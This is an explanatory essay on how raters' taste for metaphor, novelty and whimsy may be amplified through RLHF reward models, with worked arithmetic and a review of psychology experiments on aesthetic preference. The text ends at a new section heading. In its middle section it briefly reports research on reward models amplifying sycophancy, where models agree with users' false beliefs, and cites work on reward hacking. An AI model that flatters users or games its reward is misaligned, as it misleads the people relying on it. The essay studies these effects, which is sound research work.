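# Do Raters Over-Reward Figurative and Novel Language? Aesthetic Bias in Reward Models

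## How raters' taste enters a language model

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any passage plausibly. Developers then have people or other AI models pick the better of two answers to the same question, and train the assistant to write answers more like the ones picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The judges' choices depend partly on how sentences sound, so the assistant learns their taste in style too. If they give metaphors, unusual phrases and playful asides more credit than these deserve, the assistant will learn to use them more, possibly more than any judge wanted.

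Suppose someone asks why a laptop slows down when many browser tabs are open. One answer might be, "Every open tab uses some of the computer's working memory. Once that memory is full, the computer has to keep some of the data on its disk, which is far slower to read." Another might be, "Picture your computer's memory as a desk and each tab as a sheet of paper on it. Once the desk is full, every sheet you need means another walk to the filing cabinet down the hall."

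Both versions give nearly the same explanation. The desk version drops the word "disk" and adds an image, which may be better or worse depending on the reader. A rater (a person or an AI model that judges which of two answers is better, or scores one answer) picks the desk version.

### From one choice to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the usual steps. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate sample answers, mostly written by a team of about forty contractors. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, thirty-six for a set of nine. Preference data consists of records like these, each containing a prompt, two answers and a mark showing which answer the rater chose, but not why. In the laptop example,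 the answer with the desk would be marked as the chosen one.

Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the winning answer need not be good in itself. It only has to beat the one shown beside it, so raters can pick a winner even when both answers are correct. When the content is equal, raters have little besides wording to choose by. OpenAI encouraged its contractors to mark a tie when two answers seemed equally good, but it dropped the ties before training, so the training data included slight preferences for one answer's wording but no record of indifference.

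InstructGPT wrote about 256,000 answers during training, too many for a few dozen people to grade. So OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, on the contractors' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, and OpenAI trained it to score the answers contractors preferred above the ones they rejected. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. If an explanation that compares memory and disks to desks and filing cabinets scores slightly higher than a literal one, the assistant becomes more likely to use that comparison.

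*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can train the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Raters' taste still enters the model, because this method has the same optimum as training with a reward model.

OpenAI repeatedly had contractors compare answers from its current best model, then trained a new reward model on the comparisons. Raters in a later round may therefore be choosing between two metaphors, where raters in the first round chose between a metaphor and a plain answer. Developers also train a model to imitate its own outputs, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes as one way a rewarded habit of creature metaphors could spread.

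The rater may well be a machine. An AI judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to compare or score texts, whereas a reward model is trained for the purpose. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early case that introduced the method of the same name, replaced human comparisons with AI ones for harmlessness but kept human comparisons for helpfulness. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a survey of automatic scoring, Gehrmann (2025) notes that RLHF improves regularly with more data and computing, much as the rest of training does. These scaling laws have made scalable alternatives to human feedback popular. AI judges now label pairs for reward models to learn from, score answers directly during training and grade the finished assistant. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data entirely, and that nobody outside the large companies knows the balance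 of human and AI feedback behind the latest models.

Comparison is also no longer the only signal. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies two dominant signals for answers that no program can check, which are choices between answers and scores against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A rubric leaves less room for taste but doesn't eliminate it. If one of the criteria is "explains clearly", the judge still has to decide whether a metaphor is clear.

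### Figurative, novel, whimsical, apt

Complaints about assistants' prose tend to conflate several properties that a careful study has to separate. One is figurative language, which is wording that the writer does not mean literally, such as metaphor, simile and personification. "A flood of emails" is figurative because "flood" here means a large number.

A stock metaphor is figurative but hardly novel. Novelty is how unusual an expression is, and researchers measure it either by asking readers (judged novelty) or by checking the expression against a large body of text (statistical novelty). A phrase can also be novel but literal, such as "the cardiologist's spare trombone." An experiment that finds a preference for unusual wording therefore doesn't establish a preference for metaphor.

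Whimsy is playful or quirky wording that adds charm but no information. An answer about tax that adds "Yes, there is a form for this. There is always a form" is whimsical, though it contains no figure of speech. Aptness is how well a figure fits the thing it describes and the passage around it. Comparing compound interest to a snowball rolling downhill is worn but apt, because both grow faster the bigger they get. Comparing it to a lighthouse is fresher but useless, because nothing about a lighthouse grows. Even the snowball comparison would be out of place in a letter to someone who is behind on a loan.

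The desk metaphor in the laptop answer is fairly apt but not at all novel. A rater who picked that answer may have liked the image, the everyday tone or how quickly it made the point. To find out which, a researcher needs minimal pairs, texts that differ as nearly as possible in only one feature. These are difficult to write because it is hard to add a metaphor without changing anything else.

### How a slight preference grows

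Raters do not need to be very fond of metaphor for training to have a large effect. The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, as Rafailov and colleagues note. Solving the formula for the gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of choices that favor A. If raters choose the figurative version of an answer 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

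Reinforcement learning then looks for the assistant with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of answers have moved from the old ones. Developers include it because a reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, and because without it the assistant may collapse into a handful of high-scoring answers. The problem has an exact solution, which recent accounts such as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) still take as their starting point:

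new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r/β) ÷ Z.

Here r is the answer's reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so the odds of a figurative answer against a literal one grow by a factor of exp(gap/β), which is about 7.4 for a gap of 0.20 and β = 0.1. If 5% of the starting model's answers were figurative, the odds were 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of 0.39, or a share of about 28%.

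The result is sensitive to the first column of this table, all of it for β = 0.1 and a starting share of 5%:

| Raters choose the figurative version | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Figurative share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 3.3 | 15% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 75% |

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a paper on what tired or distressed raters might reward, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use illustrative numbers to show how a bias among some raters survives averaging. If a fifth of the labels lean 15 percentage points one way and the rest are neutral, the overall rate shifts from 50% to 53%. That shift may look small, but collecting more labels doesn't remove it. The same reasoning applies to style. If raters choose the metaphor 55% of the time, they could all share a mild liking for it, or a third of them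 could choose it 65% of the time while the others have no preference.

The example assumes that the reward model reproduces the 55% exactly, that every figurative answer has the same advantage over every literal one, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training only approximates the optimum. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, for which the formula gives a factor of more than 20,000 and an assistant that almost never writes a literal answer. InstructGPT did not behave that way, so the formula is better used to show which way training pushes a model and how much it can amplify a small preference than to predict how often the model will use figures. The result also depends on the starting share, because this kind of training multiplies what is already there. Under the example's assumptions, a model that used figures in one answer in a thousand would end up using them in about seven in a thousand.

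The problem remains even when figurative answers don't all have the same reward advantage. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a different trait, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that training increases a trait when answers with it have a higher average exponential weight, exp(r/β), than answers without it. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can determine which average is higher. For example, if nineteen in twenty figurative answers beat the literal version 55% of the time, and the twentieth is so misjudged that it wins only 2% of the time, the average reward advantage of figurative answers is roughly zero. At β = 0.1, training still raises their odds about sevenfold, because it drops the one bad metaphor and multiplies the nineteen that raters slightly liked.

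The same paper also tests the mechanism experimentally. For each prompt containing a user's false belief, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and rarer on the others. So a gap in reward predicts which way behaviour changes, at least for agreement. These experiments did not measure the size of the effect for metaphor.

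Repeated training on the same reward strengthens this bias. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives what happens when developers use the model from one round as the starting model for the next. The optimum after k rounds is the same as that of a single round with β/k. Two rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore multiply the odds in the laptop example by 55 and raise the figurative share to 74%. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but true quality was higher with repeated rounds than with a lower β, so the derivation does not capture all the effects of repetition.

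### When a reward is too high

This arithmetic doesn't show that the raters are wrong. The answer that compared memory to a desk may have been better, and an assistant that uses the comparison 28% of the time may be an improvement on one that seldom does. Raters over-reward a feature when they give it more credit than it is worth, and judging what it is worth requires a standard. People use three standards, often without naming them, and these can lead to different conclusions.

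The most modest standard is to treat the raters' choices as correct and test whether the reward model matches them. If raters chose the figurative version 55% of the time and the reward model's scores imply 60%, the model over-rewards figures, and in the table above that small error moves the outcome from 28% to 75%. A researcher can check this without a theory of good prose. By this standard, the rise from 5% to 28% is not an error, because the reward was accurate. The rise came from the choice of β and from optimising hard for what a slight majority preferred.

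Something similar can happen when an AI judge replaces the raters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared human raters with AI judges on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. People were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when its citations were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's. For four AI judges, the increase was 5.2 to 7.5 points, about three to four times as large. This is only a parallel, because the study looked at citations, not metaphors, and the judges had not learned from these particular raters. But the same comparison could be made for figurative language.

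A stricter standard is whether raters would stand by their choice after a second, slower reading, and whether an experienced editor would agree with it. First choices may be unreliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested RLHF annotators for choice blindness, a known psychological effect in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they picked for the one they rejected. The annotators did not detect the swaps. A preference that annotators cannot tell from its opposite is a poor basis for a reward, but this finding concerns preferences in general and casts just as much doubt on a taste for plain prose. On style specifically, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on annotator disagreement, cites earlier work for the claim that pairwise comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers.

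Who counts as an expert is open to dispute, and some data collectors deliberately reject the idea. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries were told to choose by their own opinion and disregard what the company or anyone else might value. If those people like metaphors, rewarding metaphors fits the dataset's purpose, even if an editor would dislike them. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert recalls the economist Albert Hirschman's point that people also have preferences about their preferences. Someone may enjoy a flourish and pick it while wishing they didn't fall for it, and one click can't record both the enjoyment and the wish.

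The remaining standard is the judgment of people who read the assistant every day. A rater sees the desk image once. In the worked example, someone who asks the assistant twenty questions a day would go from one figurative answer a day to five or six, and after a week may have seen the desk, or a similar image such as the kitchen counter, more often than they would like. When a model uses a word, image or construction far more often than its readers would choose, that is a verbal tic. OpenAI conceded that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming and that the problem was their growing number. Ordinary preference data cannot capture this problem because the reward scores each answer on its own, and the formula for the optimum has no term for how many earlier answers used the same image. Daily readers could therefore dislike the prose even if every rater judged carefully and the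 reward model reproduced their judgments perfectly.

### Why the bias stays out of sight

A bias of this sort can persist for a long time because nobody asked the raters about style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* prints an excerpt from OpenAI's labelling instructions, which told contractors to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Under helpfulness, the excerpt lists clear language and warns against answers that are too long or that ramble. It does not mention metaphor or humour. The rating form had a single scale from 1 to 7 for overall quality and yes-or-no questions about matters such as violent content and harmful advice. A contractor who liked a metaphor could show it only by giving the whole answer a higher mark.

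In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs of answers on a screen that blurred the text except where the mouse pointer rested, to record which words each person lingered on. In a pair about flavourings for beef patties, one rater spent unusually long on the remark that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and then chose the answer that contained it. That is one person and one item, and lingering is not the same as liking. But the form could conceal a preference for such oddities. It offered "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other" as reasons, so a rater won over by the remark would have had to select "other" or "more helpful". The study also found that raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers, so an image in the first sentence has a better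 chance of influencing the choice than a qualification in the last.

Whatever the rater's reason for a preference, the reward model makes it part of a single number. Lambert says in his lecture that this number compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and the interface's design. If the desk scores 1.3 and the disk 1.1, a reader can't tell whether the 0.2 difference is for clarity or charm. Hou and colleagues observe that the reason for a preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the rater.

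The usual quality check does not catch this bias, because it measures how often the reward model agrees with human choices it was not trained on. Those choices normally come from the same kind of rater under the same instructions. If the raters over-reward metaphor, a reward model that does so too will predict their choices better and score higher. *Aligning to Illusions* reports a related problem, in which reward models learned unstable labels with no visible change in the standard measures.

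Researchers have also found biases towards long answers and lists that come from raters' taste. These are easier to detect because words and bullet points are easy to count. Figures of speech are harder to count, and a count would not show which ones are apt. Penalizing all metaphors would remove the apt ones along with the rest. An auditor therefore needs a rater to judge each one, and that rater may share the bias being audited.

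## Experiments on why readers like figurative and unfamiliar language

Psychologists studied what makes a phrase pleasing long before reward models existed. Most of their participants were students who rated short phrases, stories or poems on numbered scales, which is a different task from choosing between two answers to a practical question. Some of the experiments are still useful here because they separate the figure of speech from things that often come with it, such as surprise or a clear mental picture, and a rater who picks a metaphor may be responding to any of these.

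### Novelty and ease

The oldest theory concerns novelty in general. Wilhelm Wundt argued in 1874 that people enjoy moderate arousal more than too little or too much, and Daniel Berlyne developed the idea in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971). Berlyne focused on arousal potential, roughly how strongly a thing stirs or alerts a person, which is highest when the thing is new. *Weapons of Mass Distraction* (Giora, Fein and colleagues, 2004) quotes a passage in which pleasure rises with arousal potential to a peak at a moderately high level, then falls to indifference and finally becomes displeasure, forming an inverted U. By this theory, readers should be indifferent to a worn phrase, pleased by a somewhat unusual one and annoyed by a baffling one. Berlyne added that repetition lowers arousal potential because each encounter makes a thing less new. Readers may therefore come to like a baffling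 phrase as it is repeated, but a phrase that starts at the peak can only become less pleasing.

In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) propose that the more easily people process an object, the more they like it. They call this ease processing fluency. In their account, it produces a mild good feeling, which people attribute to the object unless they have another explanation for it.

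Most of their evidence comes from pictures. In one experiment, participants saw slightly degraded drawings of everyday objects, each preceded by a contour flashed too briefly to notice. When the contour matched the drawing, one group recognized the object faster and another group liked the drawing more. In a second experiment, the word "dog" came before a picture of a dog, "key" before a lock and "snow" before a desk. Participants liked the pictures most when the word matched exactly and least when it was unrelated. Easy pictures produced more activity in the smiling muscle within three seconds, before participants gave any rating. The effect on liking disappeared when the experimenters told people that background music might be influencing their feelings, so the good feeling does seem to raise the rating.

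In another experiment, participants judged circles that contrasted strongly with their background to be prettier than faint ones, but only when the circles appeared briefly. This preference disappeared at ten seconds, presumably because even a faint circle was easy to see by then. The experiment did not test text, but the result suggests that ease matters more when people judge in a hurry.

Reber and colleagues can also explain the inverted U. When something is very simple, people can see why it is easy, so they don't attribute the ease to beauty. As complexity increases, the source of the ease becomes harder to spot and people attribute the feeling to beauty, until the thing is so complex that it is no longer easy. On this account, people feel the most pleasure when they expect difficulty and meet none. A reader who expects a technical explanation of computer memory and gets a comparison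 to a desk covered in paper may be in that position. The feeling of ease can also make a statement seem truer, which is a separate effect from liking it.

### A new phrase with an old one inside it

Giora and colleagues propose the optimal innovation hypothesis, which says that readers find a phrase pleasing when it is optimally innovative, rather than just novel or easy. The salient meaning of a phrase is the one that comes to mind first because it is familiar or frequent. An optimally innovative phrase prompts a new response that differs in kind from the salient one, but still lets the reader recover the salient one automatically, so that both make sense and the reader can compare them.

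One of their items, based on the familiar expression "body and soul," shows what this requires. "Bodies and souls" changes the form but hardly the meaning, so readers have nothing new to discover. "Body and sole" sounds exactly like the original but also brings to mind a foot or a shoe, so readers think of two meanings at once. "Bobby and Saul" keeps the rhythm but names two men, and few readers would recognize the original expression in it.

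The researchers made four such versions of each of 30 expressions. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University, all native Hebrew speakers, each rated one version of every expression for familiarity and pleasure. Two smaller groups had already judged how similar each new version was to the original and whether it differed in meaning. The figures below are averages over the 30 expressions, and all ratings use seven-point scales.

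| Version | Example | Similarity to original | Judged different in meaning | Familiarity | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar expression | Body and soul | – | – | 6.79 | 3.79 |
| Slight variant | Bodies and souls | 5.98 | 23% | 5.52 | 3.42 |
| Optimal innovation | Body and sole | 3.76 | 95% | 4.04 | 5.31 |
| Pure innovation | Bobby and Saul | 1.41 | 97% | 2.02 | 2.56 |

Berlyne's theory predicts the peak at moderate familiarity. It does not easily explain why the familiar expression, which should have been dull, ranked second, ahead of a slightly fresher variant. But that gap is small, and the main statistical test covered the pattern of all four averages, so it does not show that this difference is reliable. A more serious limitation is that "body and sole" is a pun, so the experiment shows that people enjoy wordplay they can decode but does not show that they enjoy metaphors.

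A later experiment in the same paper measured both reading time and pleasure. Thirty graduate students read sentences such as "Buy The Comprehensive Guide for the Political Factions in Israel" after one of three openings. The first, "You don't know your right from left?", forced readers to reinterpret the idiom as politics. The second was straightforward, and the third was an irrelevant line about singing in the shower. Averaged over 30 such sets, the sentence took 2.89 seconds to read after the reinterpreted idiom, 2.51 seconds after the straightforward opening, and 3.11 seconds after the irrelevant one. The pleasure ratings for the pairs were 4.09, 2.77 and 1.57, respectively. The most pleasing texts therefore took longer to read than the plain ones, which a simple preference for ease would not predict. But the slowest texts were the least pleasing, so extra effort added pleasure only when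 it led readers to a new meaning.

In the experiment most relevant to figurative language, sixty students read short texts that ended in a phrase used either as a metaphor or literally. In one text, a woman who has slept badly dreads looking in the mirror and seeing "a geometrical abstract painting". In its literal counterpart, she has renovated her living room and needs such a painting for the wall. On average, the students rated novel metaphors 4.02 for pleasure and the literal uses of the same phrases 3.53. Highly familiar metaphors, such as "big eyes" for someone who orders too much food, scored 3.64 and their literal uses 3.78, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers kept only the ten most familiar metaphors, the literal uses scored higher, at 4.02 to 3.60. They report this difference as significant, but the paper gives the same test statistics for it as for the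 ten most novel metaphors, so one set is probably a copying error.

If this is right, readers like a figure of speech because it is new to them, not because it is figurative. The test statistic for novel metaphors implies that the average difference in liking was about 0.36 of its standard deviation across participants. If those differences were normally distributed, about 64% of participants would have liked the figurative endings better on average. A single choice between two texts would be much noisier than an average over many items, and the stories around the phrases also differed. Still, the arithmetic in the previous section showed that a 55% preference can be enough to change an assistant's style.

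Another group of students had rated how naturally each phrase fitted its story. The novel metaphors scored 3.78 for fit and their literal counterparts 5.77. Giora and colleagues read the low fit as a sign that the literal meaning was still active in people's minds, which their theory requires. The ratings are also limited evidence that readers can over-reward novel language, since they took more pleasure in the endings that other readers found less fitting.

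Familiarity alone clearly doesn't determine what people like. The novel metaphors had familiarity scores between 1.03 and 1.97, about as low as those of puns like "Bobby and Saul", but readers found them far more pleasing. The comparison is rough because the metaphors came with a story and the puns had no context. The most likely reason for the difference is that readers could make sense of the metaphors.

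### Striking passages in stories

Literary scholars use the term foregrounding for any stylistic feature that departs from ordinary usage, including metaphor, alliteration and inverted word order. In *Foregrounding, Defamiliarization, and Affect*, Miall and Kuiken (1994) tested an old claim of literary theory that such features slow readers down and make them feel something. Three judges counted the foregrounded features in each of about 80 segments of a short story. One segment of Sean O'Faolain's "The Trout", for example, describes a path as "a lofty midnight tunnel of smooth, sinewy branches". Students read the story on a screen that timed them on each segment, then reread it and rated each segment on a five-point scale for how striking it was or how much feeling it aroused.

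Across four studies with three stories, segments with more foregrounding took longer to read (correlations of 0.27 to 0.39). Foregrounding also correlated with strikingness (0.22 to 0.45) and feeling (0.23 to 0.33). These correlations are modest, since even 0.45 accounts for only a fifth of the variation between segments. *Reading in Time* (2010), a later OnFiction post, describes a difference in reading time that sounds larger, with a highly foregrounded passage taking roughly twice as long as one with little or no foregrounding.

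None of this measured liking, since a phrase like "midnight tunnel" can strike and even move readers without making them want more of it. The design also can't establish cause, because O'Faolain may have saved his richest wording for moments that would have moved readers anyway. Miall and Kuiken considered rewriting passages to vary the foregrounding but doubted that anyone could do it without also changing the meaning. The same problem makes minimal pairs hard to write.

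Raters may also read an assistant's answer differently from a short story. Miall and Kuiken cite an experiment in which readers who believed a text was literary read it more slowly than readers who believed it was news. A rater looking for a correct answer about tax may give a figurative image less attention than a student of English would, or may notice it more because it is out of place.

### Familiar figures and apt ones

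In *The Career of Metaphor* (2005), Bowdle and Gentner propose that people understand a new metaphor as a comparison, then come to understand it as a categorization as its figurative use becomes familiar. A metaphor has a target, the thing under discussion, and a base, the thing used to describe it. In "Science is a glacier", the base has no established figurative meaning, so the reader has to compare science with glaciers and work out that both move slowly but steadily. In "A gene is a blueprint", speakers have used the base figuratively so often that "blueprint" has acquired a second meaning, anything that provides a plan, and the reader can place the gene in that category.

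Bowdle and Gentner compared metaphors ("A mind is a kitchen") with similes ("A mind is like a kitchen"), reasoning that "like" invites comparison. They had 32 undergraduates press a key as soon as they understood each statement. Novel figurative statements took 3.2 seconds as metaphors and 2.9 as similes, while conventional ones took 2.1 seconds as metaphors and 2.3 as similes. Novel metaphors therefore took about a second longer to understand than conventional ones. Literal statements took a little under two seconds, which was not reliably faster than conventional figurative statements.

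The novel figures may simply have been worse than the conventional ones. When Bowdle and Gentner had another 32 people rate aptness on a ten-point scale, novel figures averaged 4.18 and conventional ones 6.54. They also discuss a 1993 experiment by Blasko and Connine, in which people understood unfamiliar metaphors as quickly as literal meanings if the metaphors were highly apt. Bowdle and Gentner argue against this explanation because aptness did not predict, among their own novel figures, how much easier the simile was than the metaphor. With only 16 novel figures, that test could easily have missed a real relationship. *Processing metaphor*, by Dulcinati, Mazzarella and colleagues, controlled for aptness and found no clear effect of conventionality on whether people preferred the simile or the metaphor.

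This dispute over speed and grammatical form also matters for anyone who asks raters whether a figure is apt. Stock figures may score higher because speakers keep using the good ones, or because a figure feels apt when people understand it instantly. In the second case, a rater would call the desk metaphor apt partly because they had met it before. An auditor who used such ratings to decide which metaphors deserve their reward would then excuse worn metaphors and penalize new ones.

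### Vividness

*Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry* (Belfi, Vessel and Starr, 2017) examined which qualities of a poem predict how much readers like it. More than 400 people (Max Planck Society, *Pictures in your head*) read poems from a set of 111 haiku and 16 sonnets (Missouri S&T, *Research offers insight into poetry's aesthetic appeal*). After each poem they rated how vivid its imagery was, how positive its theme was, how much it aroused them emotionally and how much they liked it. Vividness was the strongest predictor of liking, followed by a positive theme. Emotional arousal was weakly related to appeal, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2017).

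The same people rated vividness and appeal within moments of each other, so someone who enjoyed a poem may have rated it higher on both. A vivid sentence also need not be figurative. "The fan starts to roar and the cursor freezes" gives a clear picture of an overloaded laptop without any metaphor. If raters respond to vividness, an assistant could satisfy them with concrete detail, though training would also reward vivid metaphors.

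Participants disagreed widely about which poems they liked, although vividness predicted liking across the group. Pooled preference data could therefore show a consistent preference for imagery even if raters disagree about nearly every individual image.

### Training and repetition

In the research that Reber and colleagues review, people without art training tend to prefer simple and symmetrical designs, while trained people prefer complex and asymmetrical ones. Musical novices prefer typical chord progressions, but experts do not. Reber and colleagues offer two explanations. Training makes complex work easier to take in, so experts may enjoy it for the same ease that novices find in simple work. Experts also apply ideas about good and bad taste, so they may mark down simple work that they enjoyed.

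The evidence on literary style is less clear. Miall and Kuiken gave the same Katherine Mansfield story to senior English students and to psychology students who rarely read literature by choice. The psychology students found it less striking overall (an average of 2.69 against 3.10), but foregrounding predicted their ratings at least as well. Van den Hoven et al., in *Individual Differences in Sensitivity to Style During Literary Reading*, expect experienced readers to have less trouble with heavily foregrounded text because they are more used to language that departs from the norm. Untrained raters therefore probably notice unusual wording as readily as editors do, but they may not like the same examples. If metaphor resembles music, they will be fonder of the typical ones.

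Expert judgment isn't necessarily a better standard, either. Reber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose a poster to take home. Those who first had to explain why they liked a poster later enjoyed their choice less than those who went with their first impression. Raters who take a slow second look at a metaphor might likewise judge it by reasons that sound respectable instead of by how much they enjoyed it.

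People generally come to like a neutral thing more after meeting it several times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Reber and colleagues cite a 1989 meta-analysis by Bornstein as evidence for the effect, and they attribute it to fluency, since a thing is easier to process the second time. Some of the experiments they review found that liking rose and then fell. In one, by Van den Bergh and Vrana, liking grew for up to nine exposures. After 27, it had grown further if the repetition was hard to notice and had dropped if it was obvious. When people disliked something from the start, repetition sometimes reduced the dislike and sometimes increased it.

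On the fluency account, people who notice that something feels easy only because it has been repeated stop attributing that ease to the thing itself. Readers will rarely notice how often an assistant writes "because", but they may well remember that it has compared something to a desk before. Liking is therefore more likely to decline for a repeated image than for a repeated function word, which is one possible explanation for users' annoyance with assistants' habits. The number nine may not apply to assistants, since nobody in these experiments was reading a chatbot's explanations.

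### Measuring how new a metaphor is

Researchers need a numerical measure of novelty to test these ideas on a large body of text. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) compares several such measures. The most direct uses human judgments. In one dataset, annotators saw four sentences at a time, each containing a metaphorical word, and picked the most novel and the most conventional. Each word appeared in six such comparisons, and the dataset's creators converted the choices into scores from −1 to +1. With a cutoff of 0.5, only 353 of 15,155 metaphorical words counted as novel. This cutoff is crude. It excludes "arrested" in "The arrested water shone and danced", which scores 0.417, even though the paper gives it as an example of a novel metaphor.

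A second method is to look the word up in a dictionary and call the metaphor novel if the word's meaning in that sentence isn't listed. A third is to write sentences for the experiment. Two linguists did this for 104 words, giving each a conventional metaphorical use and a novel one, so that the word stayed the same in both.

All of these require human labor, which a language model could reduce. The usual model-based measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a word in its context. Using natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of 3.0, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprisal of 6.9. If novel metaphors are unexpected, they should have high surprisal.

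Language models' surprisal tracks human ratings of metaphor novelty to some extent. For the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the correlation between the two was 0.42, rising to 0.50 when the model also received the rest of the sentence. When comparing a metaphor people had rated novel with one they had rated conventional, the smallest GPT-2 assigned higher surprisal to the novel one 82% of the time. The largest GPT-2 did so 78% of the time, although it is the better language model. On the linguists' matched sentences, the largest version did better, at 71% compared with 64% for the smallest.

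Word frequency probably explains the reversal. Rare words tend to have high surprisal whether or not they are used figuratively, and small models' predictions depend more on frequency than large models' do. Frequency can't distinguish the matched sentences, because the same word appears in both. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) tested this directly with Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Word rarity alone correlated with the human novelty scores at 0.66, higher than surprisal did at any model size or stage of training. Surprisal from the smallest Pythia model came closest, at 0.62, after only 128 training steps. At that point its correlation with word rarity in the training data was 0.95, so the model had learned little beyond which words are common. By the end of training,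 its correlation with novelty had fallen to about 0.45.

Surprisal is therefore a flawed measure of fresh metaphor, because it is also high for rare words used literally, like the cardiologist's trombone in the previous section, and for nonsense. Momen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model gave novel metaphors low probabilities but did not clearly separate them from meaningless ones. Someone who finds that a reward model favors high-surprisal answers has not shown that it prefers original metaphor. Human scores are safer, but they are also strongly linked to word frequency, so it is unclear whether annotators were responding to the metaphor or to an uncommon word.

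### What a hurried rater should choose

Suppose a paid rater compares several equally accurate explanations of why a laptop slows down. One uses the desk analogy. Another opens with "Your browser has bitten off more tabs than it can chew." A third includes "Every tab is a houseguest who never quite leaves the kitchen," and a fourth includes "A tab is a comma in the machine's long sleep."

The theories all predict that the comma will lose. It is too strange under Berlyne's theory, too hard to process under Reber and colleagues', and lacks the sensible second meaning that Giora and colleagues require. This prediction assumes that the rater tries to work out what the comma means, since a rater who doesn't try might mistake its obscurity for depth.

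They also predict, for different reasons, that readers should enjoy the overloaded browser. It is moderately novel, the idiom inside it makes it easy to follow, and it fits the definition of an optimal innovation almost exactly. But this prediction is about pleasure, and raters are told to choose the more helpful answer. A joke that people enjoy on a shop sign may lower an answer's score if the rater thinks the user wanted a serious reply.

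The theories make different predictions about whether raters will prefer the desk metaphor or the houseguest metaphor. Fluency favors the desk, which most readers have met before. It doesn't clearly favor the desk over a literal explanation, because people understand stock figures no faster than plain statements. To have that advantage, the desk would need to make the idea of memory easier to grasp, not just be easy to read. The results from Tel Aviv favor the houseguest, since new metaphors did better than their literal counterparts and familiar ones did not. Berlyne's curve could support either, because it does not specify in advance how much novelty is moderate for a given reader. Belfi and colleagues' finding would favor whichever image the rater sees more clearly. Foregrounding research predicts only that the houseguest will hold the rater's attention longer.

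Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, point to the same contradiction in the wider literature, where many studies link preference to ease and others to difficulty. The distinction in their title may reconcile these findings, since people may find one thing pleasant and another interesting.

Testing raters under time pressure would help to distinguish between the theories. If ease matters most in quick judgments, raters who have ten seconds should choose the desk more often than raters who have two minutes. Time pressure should have less effect on how often raters choose the overloaded browser. In the experiment with the guide to political factions, reinterpreting an idiom added only about 0.4 seconds to the reading time, which even a hurried rater can spare.

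## Experiments on whether figurative wording makes a claim seem truer or deeper

Developers ask raters to judge helpfulness and accuracy, but raters who enjoy a metaphor may be unable to set that enjoyment aside, and so may reward it even when it doesn't improve the answer. Schwarz (2023) argues that processing fluency influences judgments of both beauty and truth.

### Rhyme as reason

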